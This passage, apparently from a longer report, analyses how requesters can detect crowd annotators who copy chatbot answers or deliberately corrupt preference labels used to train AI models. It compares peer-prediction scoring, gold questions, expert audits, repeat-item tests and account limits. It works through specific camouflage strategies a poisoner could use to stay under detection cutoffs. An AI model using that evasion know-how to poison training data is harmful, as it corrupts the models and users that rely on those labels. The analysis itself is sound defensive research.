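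The overlap seems to grow as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after accounting for shared developers and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models, comparing only models of similar ability from different developers. If the trend continues, chatbot users will make fewer mistakes, but they will have a larger share of those mistakes in common.

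Some pairs of models share wrong answers much more often than others, which an average doesn't show. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares four pairs of models on difficult science questions, which each model answered repeatedly. When at least one model was wrong, the two gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time in one pair and 2.1% in another. An attacker who doesn't know which chatbots the other workers use therefore can't be sure of sharing their errors.

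Workers who use a mix of popular chatbots would still agree with each other often enough to stand out as a group. Two workers who use different models, each right 85% of the time, would agree on 89% of two-option items if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 75%. Two honest workers who are each right 75% of the time agree on only 62.5%, so an agreement score would rank the chatbot users above them in either case.

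## Telling human judgment apart from agreement with a model

An agreement score ranks chatbot users above honest workers because it gives the same credit for a match whether the worker read the item or used a model's answer. A requester paying for human judgment needs a score that gives no credit for answers a model could have supplied. The fifth premise, that checks cannot tell the malicious annotator from an honest worker, depends partly on whether such a score can work.

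Labels alone may reveal little about whether a person or a model produced them. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could pass as one more member of a group of human annotators. The test looks for evidence of similarity, so a small p-value means that the model blended in. It did so on MovieLens 100K, a set of film ratings (p = 0.004). The test did not show the same on PolitiFact, a set of political claims (p = 0.155), but that doesn't prove that the model stood out.

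### Peer prediction and cheap signals

Peer prediction methods score workers by how informative their answers are about other workers' answers, without using known correct answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a version with a forecaster to evaluate language models instead of crowd workers. The forecaster states how likely one participant is to give a certain answer, then revises that probability after seeing another participant's answer. The second participant earns the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one. An honest, informed answer should improve the forecast, because it carries information about the truth and therefore about what other informed people will say.

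In the standard theory, universal honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. The proof assumes that all participants hold the same beliefs about how their answers are related. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and prove that the result can still hold approximately without it if the pool of participants is large and varied.

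Zhang and colleagues trace peer prediction to a 2005 paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, whose method worked only if the requester knew in advance how workers' answers were correlated. Later researchers removed that requirement by having each worker answer many similar items. One such method, correlated agreement, scores two workers by how often they agree on the same item minus how often their answers match on different items. This removes the reward for always giving a popular answer. If only 5% of comments are toxic, a worker who always answers "not toxic" will agree with others very often on the same comment, but their answers will match just as often on different comments, so the score is zero.

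All of this assumes that workers can predict each other's answers only by doing the work. A chatbot gives them another way, because its answers take little effort to obtain and correlate with other people's.

Suppose half of a set of yes-or-no items are truly "yes", honest workers are right 75% of the time, a model is right 85% of the time, and all their mistakes are independent. Two honest workers agree on 62.5% of items, while an honest worker and someone who copies the model agree on 67.5%. Correlated agreement subtracts the rate at which answers to different items match, which is 50% for both pairs, so the honest pair gets 12.5 points and the pair with a copier gets 17.5. The forecasting version also wrongly favors the copier, who would earn an average of 0.063 when paired with an honest worker, compared with 0.032 for a second honest worker.

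### Removing what the model already predicts

Zhang and colleagues modify correlated agreement so that it measures only the agreement that remains after the requester accounts for a model's answer. Their procedure has five steps.

1. The requester has a model label all the items, or a sample of them.
2. The requester groups the items by the model's answer.
3. Within each group, the requester works out which pairs of answers count as agreement. Two answers agree if workers give them to the same item more often than chance would predict. For yes-or-no items this usually just means identical answers, but on a five-point preference scale "slightly better" and "clearly better" could also count.
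4. For each item a worker labeled, the requester randomly picks someone else who labeled it and adds a point if the two agree.
5. The requester then compares the worker's answer with the other person's answer to a different item in the same group, and subtracts a point if those two agree.

The worker's conditioned score is the average result, with each group counted according to its size. The paper relates this score to a measure of mutual information, which is zero when one worker's answers say nothing about the other's:

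*I*(*A*; *B* | *Z*) = Σ P(*z*) Σ | P(*a*, *b* | *z*) − P(*a* | *z*) P(*b* | *z*) |

Here *A* and *B* are the two workers' answers and *Z* is the model's. The first sum runs over the model's possible answers, and the second runs over every pair of worker answers. Each term compares how often a pair of answers occurs on the same item with how often it would occur if the two workers' answers were unrelated within the group.

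For positively related yes-or-no answers, the measure is twice the difference between the two agreement rates. Without any grouping, it is 2 × (0.625 − 0.5) = 0.25 for two honest workers and 2 × (0.675 − 0.5) = 0.35 for a copier paired with an honest worker, so the copier looks more informative than the honest worker.

Of the items that the model labels "yes", 85% are truly "yes". An honest worker says "yes" to 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 67.5% of them. Two honest workers still agree on the same item 62.5% of the time. Their answers to two different items in this group match 0.675² + 0.325² = 56.1% of the time. The difference is 6.4 points, so the measure is about 0.13.

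The copier says "yes" to every item in the group. An honest worker says "yes" 67.5% of the time whether the requester compares answers to the same item or to different ones, so the copier's score is zero. The "no" group gives the same results.

| Pair of workers | Agree on the same item | Measure without grouping | Measure within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest workers | 62.5% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
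| One honest worker, one copier | 67.5% | 0.35 | 0 |
| Two copiers with identical answers | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The honest workers keep some of their score because they sometimes contradict the model on the same items when it is wrong. Unusually skilled workers also do well. In the example, a worker who is right 95% of the time would score 0.23 when paired with an ordinary honest worker.

Simply counting how often two workers agree on an answer that differs from the model's can rank a coin-flipper above an honest worker. Zhang and colleagues also tested this simpler score. In the example, two honest workers contradict the model together on 13.75% of items, but a coin-flipper and an honest worker do so on 16.25%. The conditioned score gives the coin-flipper zero, because a random answer is as likely to match another person's answer on the same item as on a different one.

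### How well the score picked out simulated cheats

Zhang and colleagues used labels from two crowdsourcing projects. In one, Mechanical Turk workers judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. Five workers labeled each comment, and each worker labeled about 73. In the other, labelers from Prolific compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, rating on a scale from 0 to 4 which answer was better. Two ordinary labelers and two experts rated each pair, and each labeler rated about 180 pairs.

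Nobody knew which of the original workers had cheated, so the researchers treated them all as diligent and replaced some with simulated cheats. One kind submitted a model's answer to every item. Another chose labels at random, in proportion to how common each label was. A third gave the dataset's most common label 90% of the time and a random answer otherwise. Each kind made up between 0% and 20% of the crowd. The model was GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or one of three small open models (Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3.5 mini). In the main tests, the requester used separate answers from the same model that the cheats used.

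The researchers compared scoring methods by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen original worker above a randomly chosen cheat. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. On the preference pairs with GPT-4, the conditioned score reached 0.85, compared with 0.68 for Dawid-Skene and 0.65 for plain agreement. It also varied less across different mixtures of cheats. In the worst tenth of trials, the conditioned score reached at most 0.77 and Dawid-Skene at most 0.41, so in those trials Dawid-Skene tended to rank the cheats above the original workers.

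The advantage on preference pairs disappears when the cheats use a different model.

| Model used by the cheats (preference pairs) | Plain agreement | Dawid-Skene | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The weaker models probably disagreed with people often enough for Dawid-Skene to mark annotators who used them as unreliable. GPT-4 is the most relevant case because the attack needs a model that predicts people's judgments well, and the older methods failed badly against it. But the main comparison, 0.85 with 0.68, comes from only one model and one set of preference pairs.

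The results on the social media comments were more consistent. The conditioned score came first or tied for first in 15 of the 20 combinations of labeling task and model. Its average AUC never fell below 0.78, while Dawid-Skene's fell as low as 0.68. With GPT-4 on hatefulness, however, it only just beat ordinary correlated agreement, 0.85 to 0.84.

The requester doesn't need model labels for every item. In most tests, labels for half of the items were enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement, and for some models and tasks a fifth was enough. But labeling only some of the items saves little money, since labeling all 10,461 pairs would cost about $31 at the hypothetical $0.003 a pair used earlier.

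Even at 0.85, any cutoff misclassifies many workers. Zhang and colleagues found that some original workers scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they had also cheated or had received harder items. Chance alone would cause some of these errors. In the worked example, a score based on 200 labels, with one other worker's answer for each, has a standard error of about 0.07. If the requester set the cutoff halfway between the honest workers' average of 0.13 and the copiers' average of zero, about one in six honest workers would fall below it and one in six copiers would pass.

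### What conditioning fails to remove

The worked example assumes that the requester has the exact answers the cheat submitted. In practice, the requester has to query a model separately, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently the next time. Zhang and colleagues tested two assumptions about whether knowing one set of model answers removes nearly all of a correlation, first between a second set and people's labels, and then between a second set and a third. Knowing one set reduced the correlations, but generally not enough for either assumption to hold.

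The data better supported a weaker assumption, that two people's labels remain more strongly related than two copiers' labels or a copier's and a person's. This usually held when the requester used the same model as a copier. GPT-4 on preference pairs was the exception. When the requester and both copiers used separate GPT-4 answers, the copiers scored 0.256 on the mutual-information measure and two people scored 0.225. With the other four models, people scored only 0.04 to 0.05 higher than copiers. The gap was much wider on hatefulness, where people scored 0.16 to 0.19 and copiers scored 0.03 to 0.08.

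With a small change to the worked example, two copiers can score higher together than two honest workers. Suppose the model answers a fixed fifth of the items at random each time and always gives the same answers to the rest, about 94% of them correct. Its overall accuracy is still 85%. Among the items that the requester's copy of the model labels "yes", copiers say "no" only on those the model answers at random. Because their "no" answers fall on the same small set of items, two copiers score 0.16 together, compared with 0.13 for two honest workers and 0.07 for a copier and an honest worker.

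Copiers gain from this only if they often work on the same items as other copiers. If three of the five workers on every item copy the model, each copier averages 0.115 and each honest worker 0.084, so the copiers rank higher. In the published tests, model users never exceeded 20% of the crowd, which may be why the conditioned score still worked with GPT-4. The conditioned score could fail on a platform where most workers use chatbots.

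The choice of model matters at least as much. Suppose the copier and the requester use two different models, each right 85% of the time, whose errors have a correlation of *ρ*. Paired with an honest worker, the copier then scores about

0.18 × (1 − *ρ*)

Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 among leading chatbots, but they found a correlation of 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one. At 0.56, the copier scores 0.08 and still ranks below an honest worker. If the correlation is below about 0.29, the copier ranks higher. A copier could escape the check by using an unusual model that predicts people well, if one is available.

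Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score once for each model that workers might be using and keeping the lowest result. Someone who does the work themselves should score reasonably well every time, while someone who copies a model should score badly when the requester tests for that model. The method worked in a test where each cheat used one of two models and the requester had answers from both. The test didn't include cheats who used a model the requester hadn't listed.

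Workers can also vary how they use chatbots. An attacker who asks which answer most annotators would choose, or takes a vote among several chatbots, will submit different labels from someone who asks one chatbot for its own opinion. The requester would have to try these methods too, and each additional set of model answers makes honest workers more likely to get a low score by chance.

Zhang and colleagues worry less about cheats who each use a different model, because Dawid-Skene can then identify them as outliers. This is less reassuring now than when the researchers ran their tests, because leading chatbots' errors are strongly correlated.

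### Lazy workers and strategic ones

The paper's strongest guarantees and its simulations of cheating both concern workers who only want to avoid effort. For naive strategies, which mix honest answers at random with noise or a model's output, Zhang and colleagues prove that honest work earns the highest expected score if the answers of two honest workers remain more strongly related than those of any pair that includes a copier.

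A guarantee against every possible strategy, up to a small error, needs the two stronger assumptions that failed in the tests. Zhang and colleagues show why with a constructed case in which two workers each form an honest opinion, also ask a model, and report "yes" if either answer is "yes". When the paper's measure of the leftover correlation between the model's answers is 0.1, honest reports score 0.56 and blended reports score 0.64. They conclude that detecting arbitrary cheating may require checking many answers against known truth.

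Peer prediction pays the most for honest answers, which is useful against workers who care only about pay. But a poisoner will accept a slightly lower score to corrupt the target items, so long as the score stays above the cutoff.

In the original worked example, suppose the poisoner submits the model's answers on 95% of items and deliberately wrong labels on the other 5%, all of which the model labeled correctly. The poisoner's conditioned score is about −0.015, compared with zero for the time-saver. The requester can't tell the two apart from 200 labels, because the standard error is about 0.07. A low score shows that a worker has added little beyond the model's answers, but it doesn't show that the worker is malicious.

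The poisoner can raise the score by doing more of the job honestly. If the poisoner picks the extra items at random, they must judge about 62% of all items properly to reach the halfway cutoff in the example. The attack would then save about 30% of the time an honest worker spends, down from 87%, using the earlier figures of two minutes to judge a pair and ten seconds to copy an answer. So even a score that can't identify malice could make camouflage take much more time.

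A more careful poisoner would read only the items on which the model is likely to be wrong, since human judgment adds most there. In the earlier example, the model answers a fifth of the items at random. A worker who judged only that fifth honestly and copied the model's answers on the rest would score 0.12, nearly the 0.13 of someone who reads everything. Adding wrong labels on 5% of the items would lower the score only to about 0.105, and the poisoner would still save 69% of an honest worker's time. The guarantee for naive strategies doesn't cover this one, because the worker doesn't choose at random which items to read.

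How well this works depends on whether the poisoner can find the model's mistakes. In the example, asking the model several times would reveal every unstable item, but real models make many of the same errors each time. Comparing different chatbots would reveal some of these repeated errors, but not the ones the chatbots share. A poisoner who read a fifth of the items but could not tell where the model was likely to be wrong would score only about 0.01. The score with current models probably lies between these extremes, and an experiment could measure it by having people overrule a model only where several models disagree.

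The requester could also check how often another worker supports a worker's contradictions of the model. In the example, another honest worker supports 42% of an honest worker's contradictions but only 25% of a poisoner's deliberate errors. With ten such errors in 200 labels, that means two or three supporting votes instead of about four, a difference too small to be convincing. The poisoner who reads the unstable fifth would look even better than an honest worker, because the ten malicious contradictions would be mixed with about 20 honest ones, and other workers would support half of all 30.

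### A better model leaves less for people to add

The five models in these tests are now old, and three were small even at the time. Zhang and colleagues chose them partly because Llama and Gemini refused to answer the questions about toxicity. More accurate models would leave the conditioned score with less to measure. In the worked example, two honest workers score

4*p*(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1)²

where *p* is the model's accuracy and *a* is each worker's. With workers at 75%, the result is 0.13 for a model that is right 85% of the time, 0.07 at 92%, and 0.05 at 95%. The 2026 chatbots that Hossain and colleagues tested were right on 91% to 93% of preference pairs. At 95%, the requester would need about 1,300 labels per worker to separate honest workers from copiers as well as 200 labels do at 85%.

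Zhang and colleagues warn that if models become much better than people, agreement among workers beyond the model's answer may no longer reflect the truth. If a model correctly answers Canberra in the earlier example and many workers say Sydney, the conditioned score rewards the workers' shared mistake, and a worker who knows the right answer gains nothing from knowing it.

Ordinary crowd workers may already provide too little reliable judgment for the score to work well on some tasks. Nakamura and colleagues found that crowd workers agreed with careful coders less than the models did, and disagreed more with one another on texts that divided the models. Their disagreement, measured by the Gini impurity (zero when everyone gives the same label), was 14 percentage points higher on the ten texts that divided the models most than on the ten that divided them least. The texts that divide the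 models are the ones where a requester would hope to learn something from people that the models don't provide.

The score is still useful on subjective tasks, where no model's opinion can replace that of the people being asked. If a developer wants to know which answer a particular group prefers, members of that group can add information no matter how capable the model is.

### Replications and other methods

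The paper describing the method passed peer review and appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, under the slightly different title *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025). No one seems to have independently replicated its results or tested the method on workers who knew about the score and tried to beat it. Both would be more informative than further simulations of lazy workers.

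Older research looks for workers who collude. *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* (Song, Liu and Zhang, 2021) combines the search for colluding workers with the estimation of the true labels. People who copy from the same chatbot resemble colluders even if they have never met, so such a method might find them without the requester having to guess which model they used. It would still have difficulty telling the poisoner from workers who used the chatbot to save time, because both would appear in the same group.

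Requesters could also ask annotators to explain some of their choices, since explanations give requesters more to compare than clicks do. Zhang and colleagues tried an extension for written answers on reviews of 500 research papers. They had GPT-4 convert each review into 19 scores for opinions on matters such as clarity and novelty, removed the part of the scores that pointed in the same direction as those of a model-written review, and compared what was left. This separated human reviewers from simulated cheats better than ordinary similarity did, but the mathematical guarantees don't cover the extension, and the researchers see much room for improvement.

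Another approach does not rely on workers' records. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2025) study attackers who know the truth, can see every honest report and can work together. If up to k workers may be attackers, their rule for yes-or-no reports drops the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. For example, if three of five workers say "yes" and one may be an attacker, the rule removes one "yes" and one "no", which leaves "yes" with a probability of two-thirds. Guo and Kong prove that, for one common measure of error, no other rule does better in the worst case if attackers are a small enough share of the workers.

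Camouflage doesn't help an attacker against this rule, because annotators gain no influence from past agreement. But the rule offers little protection on small panels. With three labels and one attacker, it removes one "yes" and one "no" from any split vote and keeps the majority answer, so the attacker wins as often as under majority voting.

Guo and Kong also describe two peer prediction methods for crowds that contain both self-interested workers and adversaries. One guarantees that a self-interested worker can gain almost nothing by lying if the other self-interested workers answer honestly. This protects honest workers' incentive to be honest, but it doesn't identify the adversaries or prevent someone from submitting a wrong label if they are willing to lose money.

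## Checks that do not rest on agreement, and what they cost

Even a conditioned score compares workers with one another, and it loses power as models improve. A requester can also compare labels with known answers, ask the same question twice, record how people work, or limit how much any one person labels. Some of these checks can reveal that a worker used a model, and others that a label is wrong. None detects intent directly, although a pattern of wrong labels can suggest it.

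### Gold questions that models get wrong

An ordinary gold question tests whether a worker's answer is right, so a worker who submits an accurate model's answers will usually pass. If a model is right on 90% of the questions and honest workers are right on 75%, raising the pass mark removes honest workers first. In Chen and colleagues' test, even simulated attackers without a chatbot scored about as well as honest workers on gold questions.

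Attention checks, which test only whether someone has read the instructions, are even easier for a model to pass. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) built a test survey in which three small open-weight models passed every attention check.

A gold question that models get wrong and people get right would be much more useful. Suppose honest workers answer 90% of these questions correctly and people who copy from a model answer 10% correctly. If the requester asks five and requires three right answers, about 99% of honest workers will pass and fewer than 1% of copiers will. The test detects model use but not malice, because people who copy to save time would fail along with people who copy to poison the data.

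Finding such questions takes many labels. In Kohli's comparison of nine models with panels of 100 people, all nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 of 1,000 items. At that rate, a requester would need to screen about 390 items to find 20 candidates, which would take 3,900 labels if ten careful people labeled each item. Many of the candidates would also be unusable. If 60 people out of 100 disagree with the models, the other 40 would fail the question despite doing the work.

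The requester could save money by testing only one model and keeping the questions it gets wrong, but other models will get some of them right. On the preference pairs Hossain and colleagues tested, when one leading chatbot was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time. Someone using the second chatbot would therefore get about 40% of these questions right and pass the five-question test nearly a third of the time.

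The questions also go out of date. Xu and Malkin finished collecting data in August 2025, and they note that every major provider released new models before they finished their analysis. If an update raised a chatbot's score on the special questions from 10% to 50%, half the people copying from it would pass. The requester would have to keep retesting the questions on new models and replace any that workers had shared with each other.

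Questions without a right answer can also separate people from models. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people they suspected of using a model, 16 named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153. When asked the shape of a red ball, 80% of the suspected users said "sphere" or "spherical", while 69% of the others said "round" or "circle". But a question about dinner guests would stand out among preference pairs, and an attacker could answer it without using a model.

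The requester could instead ask questions that people tend to get wrong and models get right. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) suggests using difficult reasoning tasks, because models playing the part of different people don't reproduce those people's limitations. Better models wouldn't make these questions obsolete. However, this check treats unusually good answers as suspicious, which penalizes the most skilled annotators. A chatbot user could also avoid suspicion by making a few deliberate mistakes.

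### What expert audits can show

In an audit, an expert relabels some of a worker's items and compares the results. This can find wrong labels however the worker produced them. If a worker has corrupted 5% of their labels, an audit of 59 randomly chosen items has about a 95% chance of including at least one corrupted label, because the chance of missing them all is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%.

The auditor would not know which wrong labels were deliberate. The attacker in the running example has a total error rate of 19.25%, so an auditor who checked 59 labels would find about 11 wrong, only about three of them deliberate. An annotator who submitted all the model's answers to save time, 15% of which are wrong, would have about nine wrong labels in a sample of the same size.

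The requester would need to audit about 470 labels from each account to distinguish an error rate of 19.25% from one of 15%, with an 80% chance of catching the attacker and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging the time-saver. An agreement check would need a similar number of labels, but here an expert has to judge every item. At two minutes each, the audit would take nearly 16 hours per account. In both of Tahmasebian and colleagues' datasets, the average worker supplied fewer labels than the audit would need.

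Experts can be wrong too, or hold a different opinion, as OpenAI's researchers often did on the hardest summary comparisons. On comparisons like those, an expert's disagreement is weak evidence that a label is wrong, and even weaker evidence that the worker meant harm.

### Auditing the most important items first

A requester often knows which subjects would be most damaging to get wrong, such as medical advice or the safety of a company's products. Suppose a worker labels 1,000 pairs and corrupts 50 of them, including 40 of the 100 pairs on one such subject. The worker's labels are 5% corrupt overall but 40% corrupt on that subject.

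The next table shows how much this concentration helps. The last column gives roughly how many audits it takes to distinguish the attacker from someone with a 15% error rate, using the same 80% and 5% chances as before.

| Share of audited group that is corrupt | Audits for a 95% chance of including a corrupt label | Audits to distinguish the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 11,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 470 |
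| 20% | 14 | 35 |
| 40% | 6 | 10 |

On the sensitive subject, the attacker's error rate is 49%, because the model is also wrong on nine of the 60 labels that the attacker did not change. If the requester audits ten labels and flags anyone with at least four errors, the check will catch this attacker about 81% of the time.

Important items may also be harder than average. If honest mistakes affect 35% of labels on the subject instead of 15%, the requester needs about 21 audits instead of ten, which is still far fewer than 470. A more serious problem is that the requester may choose the wrong subject. Audits of medical advice would not affect an attacker who wants to promote an obscure product, so the requester should still check some items at random.

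The expert could audit all 100 pairs on the subject in 200 minutes, and the requester could replace the workers' labels with the expert's. The attacker's 40 wrong labels would then have no effect, even if the requester never learned who submitted them or why. Because the expert labels each pair only once, however many workers judged it, the time required depends on the number of important items, not the number of accounts to investigate.

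The direction of the errors can be some evidence of intent. If honest mistakes are equally likely to help or hurt a particular company, the chance that five mistakes all help it is 1 in 32. But a model may favor the company too, and an honest worker may like its products. The requester could check whether the model makes the same mistakes. If it doesn't, the pattern is more suspicious, though not proof.

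### Asking the same question twice

A self-consistency filter removes workers who contradict themselves, without requiring expert answers or comparisons between workers. It detects unstable answers, which may or may not be wrong.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found many such answers in two datasets of human ratings. In one, an annotator saw the same exchange of greetings three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In the other, annotators rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, on a scale from 0 to 100. On three pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

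To measure consistency across the harm dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They divided the variation in each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings were about as scattered within a theme as across unrelated requests.

They report that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's classification of 18.6% of the requests as harmful or harmless. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so removing them made the combined judgments stricter. According to a more detailed account of the test, they repeatedly drew panels of five annotators. The majority classification changed for 17 requests when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they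 drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% may therefore combine more than one comparison.

A large change doesn't show that the filtered labels are better. Requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so an annotator who notices the differences may get a higher ratio than one who treats them all alike. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They found that annotators' age, politics and other traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so a requester couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

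A simpler test is to repeat some items exactly. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others between an item and its repeat, and estimate that this adds 5% to 10% to the cost. In their example, 500 repeated labels add $250 to a $5,000 job.

A chatbot user would probably pass a repeated-item test more easily than an honest person. This is an inference from how consistent some models are, not a finding of the study. One small model that Nakamura and colleagues ran ten times changed its answer at least once on only 2% to 3% of texts. Suppose the requester repeats 20 items and requires 16 matching answers. An honest worker who gives the same answer 80% of the time would fail 37% of the time, while a chatbot user who repeats 97% of answers would almost never fail. A poisoner could pass just by giving the same wrong label both times.

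The filter could therefore remove honest people and raise the share of chatbot users. *Two-Faced Social Agents* likewise warns that consistency tests may miss models, and suggests that too much uniformity may be a warning sign. A requester could look more closely at workers who never contradict themselves, but some of them will be careful or have good memories.

### Recording how people work

Timing, keystrokes and similar records can reveal model use but not whether a label is right. Xu and Malkin found that the most useful sign of model use was copying at least ten words from the survey and pasting in at least ten from elsewhere. The number of mouse clicks was little help, averaging 72 for suspected model users and 69 for the others. Checking for frequent switching between browser tabs missed many suspected users and flagged many other people. Xu and Malkin had no independent record of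 who had used a model, so these comparisons depend on their own judgments.

Pasting, the best sign of chatbot use, is much weaker evidence for labels, because an annotator who clicks on an answer has nothing to paste. The requester could still record when annotators copy the task text, but photographing the screen with a phone would leave no trace. Honest annotators may also copy text to check a fact. Prevention is hard too, since blocking copying and giving explicit instructions only reduced chatbot use in the 2023 Prolific experiments.

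A requester who asks for written explanations gets more evidence, but detectors struggle when a model imitates a particular person. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, had models complete surveys in the style of real respondents, and existing detectors did little better than chance. The researchers' method compares each person's answers with those of five people known to have written their answers themselves. It looks for habits typical of models, such as answering too many optional questions or writing answers of similar length.

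When Wang and colleagues set their method to wrongly flag 5% of human respondents, it caught 27.7% of the imitations. If 100 of 1,000 annotators submitted imitations, the method would flag about 28 of them and 45 honest annotators. It also needs several written answers from each person, so it could not check a set of two-option labels.

An automated agent that completes a task without a person may be easier to catch. Xu and Malkin tested three commercial browser agents in February 2026. The agents completed 63 surveys and admitted to using AI in 61 of them when asked. One agent also typed without producing any of the keyboard signals that a person's typing would. But an attacker could answer the question about AI by hand or tell the agent to lie.

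Requesters can go further and require screen recording or a locked browser like those universities use for exams. Xu and Malkin suggest both, but describe screen recording as a last resort because it invades privacy and people can still get around it. At home, an annotator can use a chatbot on a second device. A supervised office would make this much harder, but it would cost more and exclude people who can work only from home.

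Effective supervision would make the attack laborious, even though it can't detect intent. In the earlier example, a chatbot reduced the attacker's work from more than 33 hours to a little over four, and supervision would remove that saving. The attacker could still submit some wrong labels, but would have to label the rest honestly to earn the requester's trust.

Much of the burden of these checks falls on honest annotators. A screen recording may capture private messages, and a locked browser may block translation software or tools for people with disabilities. People who are wrongly accused can also lose their pay. Among the researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed model-written answers, 39% rejected submissions and 16% withheld payment. Writing style and speed, the signs they relied on most, don't prove that someone used a model. Xu and Malkin paid everyone,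 including those they suspected, so no one lost pay over a mistaken accusation.

### Identity checks and limits on each account

Identity checks make it harder for one person to run several accounts or to return under a new name after a ban. But they don't show how that person produces labels, so a malicious annotator with one verified account would pass, as would someone who pays to use a verified worker's account. Checking official documents also means storing sensitive data and excludes people who don't have the right papers. Checking internet addresses is less intrusive but less reliable, because people at the same university or company may share them.

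Random assignment limits an attacker's choice of targets but does not detect attacks. Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that limiting this choice matters. When attackers could see the honest labels on 30% of items, Chen and colleagues' attack, which lets attackers choose their own items, overturned an average of 0.92% of the correct labels, compared with 0.14% for an earlier attack designed for workers with assigned items. The two attacks differ in other ways too, so the choice of items may not explain the whole gap. The attackers also did better when each labeled a larger share of the dataset.

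A requester can limit the share of labels an attacker corrupts by capping how many each account may label. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs with one label each, and the cap is 200. An attacker who corrupts 5% of one account's 200 labels changes ten, or 0.01% of the dataset. To change 0.3%, which was enough in some of the 2024 experiments, the attacker would need 30 accounts. A cap is therefore much more effective when combined with identity checks.

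An overall limit may still let one person label a large share of a small subject. If the dataset has 500 pairs about a rare disease, an account that labels 100 of them supplies a fifth of the training labels on that disease. A limit of ten pairs per subject would reduce that share to 2%, but the requester would need at least 50 annotators who know enough about the disease.

These limits also affect honest workers. Skilled annotators earn less once they reach the limit, and the requester has to recruit and train more people. Random assignment can give people material that they don't understand or find distressing. If the requester lets them skip it, an attacker can also skip items until the targeted ones appear.

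Limiting how many items each account can label also makes attackers harder to identify. A random audit would need 470 labels from an account to distinguish an attacker from a time-saver, and an account with only 200 labels cannot provide them. A requester who sets small limits must therefore rely on those limits to contain the damage and on experts to check the most important items, and may never find out who corrupted the data.
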